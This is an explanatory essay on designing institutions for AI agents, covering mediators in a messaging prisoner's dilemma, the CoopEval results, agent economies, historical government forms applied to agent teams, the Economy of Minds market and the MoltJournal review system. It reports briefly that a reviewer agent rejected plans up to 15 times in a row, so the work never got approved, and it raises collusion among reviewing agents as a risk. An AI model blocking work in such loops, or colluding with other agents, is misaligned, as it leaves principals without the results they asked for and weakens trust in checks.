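Suppose two sellers use agents to contact buyers, and each agent can send a few messages (cooperate) or hundreds (defect). Each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, because buyers then stop reading. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both agents defect and earn 1 each.

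Their marketplace could offer a mediator, a program that chooses for any agent that delegates to it. Everyone knows its plan in advance. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for the one that delegated if only one does. An agent that doesn't delegate can still cooperate or defect directly, as before.

| What the other agent does | Earnings from delegating | Earnings from defecting directly | Earnings from cooperating directly |
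|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects directly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates directly | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If the other agent delegates, delegating too earns 3, while defecting directly earns 1 because the mediator then defects. If the other agent defects directly, the mediator defects in return, so delegating earns 1, the same as defecting directly. If the other agent cooperates directly, the mediator defects and delegating earns 5. Delegating is therefore never worse than either direct choice, and it is better than both when the other agent delegates too.

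Both agents could still get stuck defecting directly, because an agent that delegates alone gains nothing, though it also loses nothing. If an agent thinks there is even a 10% chance that the other will delegate, it can expect to earn 0.2 more by delegating than by defecting.

The programs described earlier that cooperate after reading each other's code reach the same result, but a mediator needs control of the delegated move rather than access to anyone's code. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that in the standard model an agent cannot pretend to delegate and then act on its own. On a real marketplace, a seller with a second account could delegate with one agent and use the other to flood buyers.

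Small changes to the mediator can also make delegating unsafe. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace where agents design mediators and vote on which to use. Their instructions include a warning that cancelling a trade when only one party delegates prevents exploitation but may discourage use. In the messaging example, a mediator that sent nothing when only one agent delegated would leave that agent with 0, making delegating worse than defecting whenever the other agent defected. A fee has the same effect unless the mediator charges it only when both agents delegate. The mediator could then charge each agent almost 2, since each would earn 1 without the mediator.

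In larger groups, punishing someone who refuses to delegate to a mediator can hurt those who do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of diners choosing restaurants, where a mediator could punish one diner by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, but they would all suffer from the crowd. The paper proposes a mediator that makes only changes that leave no delegating agent worse off.

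Language models seem able to use mediators. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, in four games with a similar conflict. On a scale from 0% (what players earn if all defect) to 100% (what they earn if all cooperate), the models averaged 7% without help and 70% with mediators they had proposed and voted on. They reached 80% with contracts that included payments between players, but only 23% to 32% when shown each other's past behaviour.

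GPT-4o, the oldest model, reached 24% under mediators, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 85% to 87%. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best choice but then picked at random to stay unpredictable. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to better-scoring models, cooperation under mediators became complete.

Cooperation between the players can harm others. The two price-fixing firms described earlier would willingly join a mediator that kept their output low, at their buyers' expense. A marketplace should therefore check whether the cooperation would harm anyone else before it offers a mediator.

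### What players know and can prove

Operators also make strategic choices earlier, when they decide which agent to deploy. In *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2025), Omer Madmon and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel argue that mediators should influence these choices too. They use "mediator" to mean anyone who can restrict the options, offer payments, recommend a choice or reveal information.

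In the paper's main example, two companies build agents to negotiate a contract with each other. Each company chooses either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the first company earns 4.62 and the second earns 3.85.

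The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company loses 0.05, so it would veto the ban if it could. The first company gains 0.72 and could easily compensate the second. The tool's seller also loses business. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can harm participants and outsiders, and suggest requiring mediation to leave no participant worse off. They also concede that some markets work better without intervention.

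Another of their mediators only makes recommendations. Two companies must each choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in structured messages. If both use ordinary language, the first company earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both use structured messages, those earnings are reversed, and if they choose different formats, each loses 2. When they choose independently, they can end up mismatched about half the time and earn an average of only 0.92 each. A mediator that tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both raises the average to 4 each. Neither company gains by ignoring the recommendation if it expects the other to follow it. This layer is fully opt-in because both companies keep all their original choices.

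A mediator that knows more than the players can also help by sharing information, although it may not share everything. In another example, a platform knows what users want from agents, but the developers do not. Each developer would do best if the platform told them exactly what users want. But the platform also wants the agents to differ from one another, so it adds a different error to the recommendation it gives each developer. The developers still follow the recommendations because inaccurate information is better than none.

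The mediator's task is harder when the players know things it doesn't. Suppose two delivery agents want the same loading bay at nine o'clock. If delayed, one would lose 10 and the other 2. If the mediator cannot check their claims, both will say they would lose 10, and it can only choose at random. It then prevents an average loss of 6, instead of the 10 it could prevent if it knew their true losses.

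*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) calls a mediator weak if players can misreport to it and strong if it can verify what they report. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) describes a related case in which players can stay silent but cannot lie. That is enough for the loading bay, because the mediator can treat silence as a claim of 2, so the agent with the urgent delivery will show its contract. If agents can't prove their claims, the mediator has to give them a reason to be honest, for example by selling the slot in a second-price auction.

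GPT-4o's results suggest that players may also differ in ability. Madmon and Tennenholtz leave the study of mediators for agents of unequal ability to future work, and they report no experiments.

### Economies for agents

A mediator adds one choice to an existing system. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider whole markets in which agents trade with each other, which they call sandbox economies. They classify these markets by whether somebody planned them and by how easily they and the human economy affect each other.

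| | Mostly sealed off from the human economy | Open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A simulated market for testing agents | An agent market whose currency people can exchange for money |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade with each other because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that shop on existing sites |

"Virtual Agent Economies", a paper written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, predicts that an open economy of AI agents will emerge spontaneously unless somebody acts to prevent it. No single company can seal it off, because agents and money can enter through any other company. The paper compares the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. A similar crash among agents could spread to people's savings.

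One proposed barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money. But a completely sealed agent economy would be useless to people, so some effects will always reach the outside economy. Suppose people own agent credits worth $10 million and can exchange at most $100,000 of them a day. If the credits lose half their value in an hour, the limit prevents a rush of withdrawals, but the owners are still $5 million poorer. The agents may also use computing power that people need, which raises its price outside the sandbox without anyone exchanging a credit.

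Tomašev and colleagues also propose an auction, based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, to share resources such as computing power and datasets fairly. Each user receives the same number of credits for their agents to bid with. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

Suppose Ines and Jo each receive 100 credits. Ines values an evening of computing at 70 credits and a dataset at 30, while Jo values them at 20 and 80. In two second-price auctions, Ines gets the computing for 20 and Jo gets the dataset for 30. Ines values her computing and remaining 80 credits at 150, and Jo's dataset and remaining 70 credits at 100. Jo values his own result at 150 and hers at 100, so neither envies the other.

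The paper acknowledges that equal credits do not make the agents equally good. If Ines and Jo each buy five hours of computing, the auction passes the envy test, even if Ines's agent finishes twenty tasks in that time and Jo's finishes five. A better agent may also bid more skilfully. People who have no agent, or don't want to use one, get nothing from the auction unless somebody represents them another way. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it would need a way to check that nobody collects credits under several names.

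### Human institutions rebuilt for agents

The idea of building institutions for software long predates language models. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) sets out a formal design for "electronic institutions", which could serve agents alone or agents and people together. Its main example is a Spanish fish market, divided into scenes such as registration, the auction and payment. Each role has a list of messages it may send in each scene. A buyer can bid only after registering, because the software offers no other route to the auction.

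This design doesn't require anyone to know how an agent reasons, since agents can act only by sending permitted messages. It works well for regulating the order of bids and payments, but it cannot by itself verify that the fish is fresh.

A human market's rules may not produce the same results when AI agents do the trading. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Markets of language-model agents approached the equilibrium price more slowly than markets of people, or never reached it, and allocated goods less efficiently.

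Fei, Guo and Xiao (April 2026) tried a wider range of human designs in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*. They turned seven historical forms of government into procedures for teams of AI agents and compared how the teams performed on office tasks. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on 23 fairly short tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

| Form of government | How the agents work | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
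|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent works alone | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | A chain of specialists with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | A chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | A longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five reviewers can each reject the work | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
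| Edo Japan | Four agents work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven agents vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The best form differed by model. The Tang system worked very well with MiniMax, but with Kimi the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the agents used all 32 permitted steps without getting approval. A limit on consecutive rejections would prevent these loops, but it would also let some bad plans through.

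On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst forms shrank from about 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12. The Qin-Han chain finished in the top three of eight in all six comparisons, so it may be the safest choice when a designer cannot test alternatives. But Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, form and task set only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Their agents also shared a goal, so the results provide little evidence about governing agents whose principals want different things, as real governments have to do.

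### Economy of Minds

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere organised agents through a market instead. In the system that Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, describe, agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task:

1. Each agent checks whether the current situation is one it handles. Among those that qualify, the highest bidder acts.
2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the system.
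3. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.
4. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones, which are either variations on rich agents or corrected versions of failed ones.

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5, a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5 from the solver. The solver receives 8 from the checker, and the checker collects 10. Their gains are 3, 3 and 2 respectively. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the others still profit. But a checker that keeps losing goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the solver for its work. Losses therefore eventually reach the earlier agents, without a manager assigning blame.

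On a set of mathematics problems, agents based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% after training in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%. One unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%. On financial research, the average was 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent, even though each agent in the market could use only one tool.

In finance, the average fell to 48.0% without the auction and to 26.0% without the corrected versions of failed agents. Replacing failed agents seems to have mattered more than having agents bid against each other.

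John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports that the societies had only 10 to 17 agents. The team still plans to compare them with single models given the same amount of computing, and to let agents propose changes to the market's rules, which people currently write.

In a test of a different market, reported in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents on a cheap model achieved 82% of the improvement that a much stronger model offered, at about a tenth of its cost. Both systems show that a market can organise work among agents, but not how agents behave when rival companies own them and keep the profits.

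### A journal where reviews buy publication

MoltJournal, Törnberg's journal for AI agents, does involve separate operators. Operators earn credits when their agents provide adequate reviews or editorial decisions, and they spend credits to submit papers, in proportion to the reviewing each paper needs. Reviewing capacity should therefore grow with submissions, as it does at conferences that require authors to review.

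The credits belong to the operator, which cannot escape its obligations by replacing an agent. The journal publishes its rules in a form that agents can read, and it logs every decision publicly. It judges a paper's soundness separately from its importance, so it can still publish a dull but correct replication.

Credits ensure a supply of reviews but not their quality. To guard against collusion and shared errors, Törnberg proposes having other agents assess the reviews, choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and allowing appeals.

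Nobody has yet published results on whether these added rules work. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, such as compulsory and voluntary reviewing, and counting how many planted errors each group finds. Such a test is nearly impossible with human journals because their authors, subjects and budgets differ.

### Separate systems or shared rules

Such experiments are easy to run, which is a strong argument for separate systems. A designer can restart an agent market a hundred times with one rule changed, and a bad rule harms few people if the market is well sealed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk industries might require agents to pass through a sealed test market before they enter the real one. But a rule that works among agents may fail once people join, because people get tired, respond more slowly and want different things.

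Voluntary entry is the other main attraction, since a new system needs only enough willing participants to be useful. But the system can harm people who stay out. Suppose a shopper wants an unusual lamp and each of 100 sellers has a 3% chance of stocking one, so she has a 95% chance of finding it. If 80 sellers move to a market that admits only agents, her chance falls to 46%. The old market's rules haven't changed, but unless she gets an agent, she will now usually go without the lamp.

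Once enough sellers have left the old market, people who distrust agents or cannot afford a good one may feel pressure to use one anyway. The difficulty of switching can keep a better system from starting, but it can also trap people in a worse one after others have moved. A marketplace could reduce the harm by requiring sellers in the agent market to list the same goods at the same prices in the old one.

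People can lose protections as well. A shopper may be used to returns, ratings and a complaints desk, but a new agent market does not have to offer them unless the law requires it. Her agent's bad purchases still cost her money, so a designer should carry over the protections that principals need, even if the agents have no use for them.

Separation seems most useful for work that agents do mainly with each other, such as dividing computing power or checking machine-written proofs. It is much less useful when people and agents want the same scarce thing. If a resale site reserves 20 of its 100 handbags for agents, people have 20 fewer to choose from, so the site still has to decide how to divide the handbags fairly. An opt-in mediator is often a better first step than a separate market, because everyone keeps trading in the same place. The marketplace should also track how shoppers without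 agents fare, and change the new rules if those shoppers find less of what they want.
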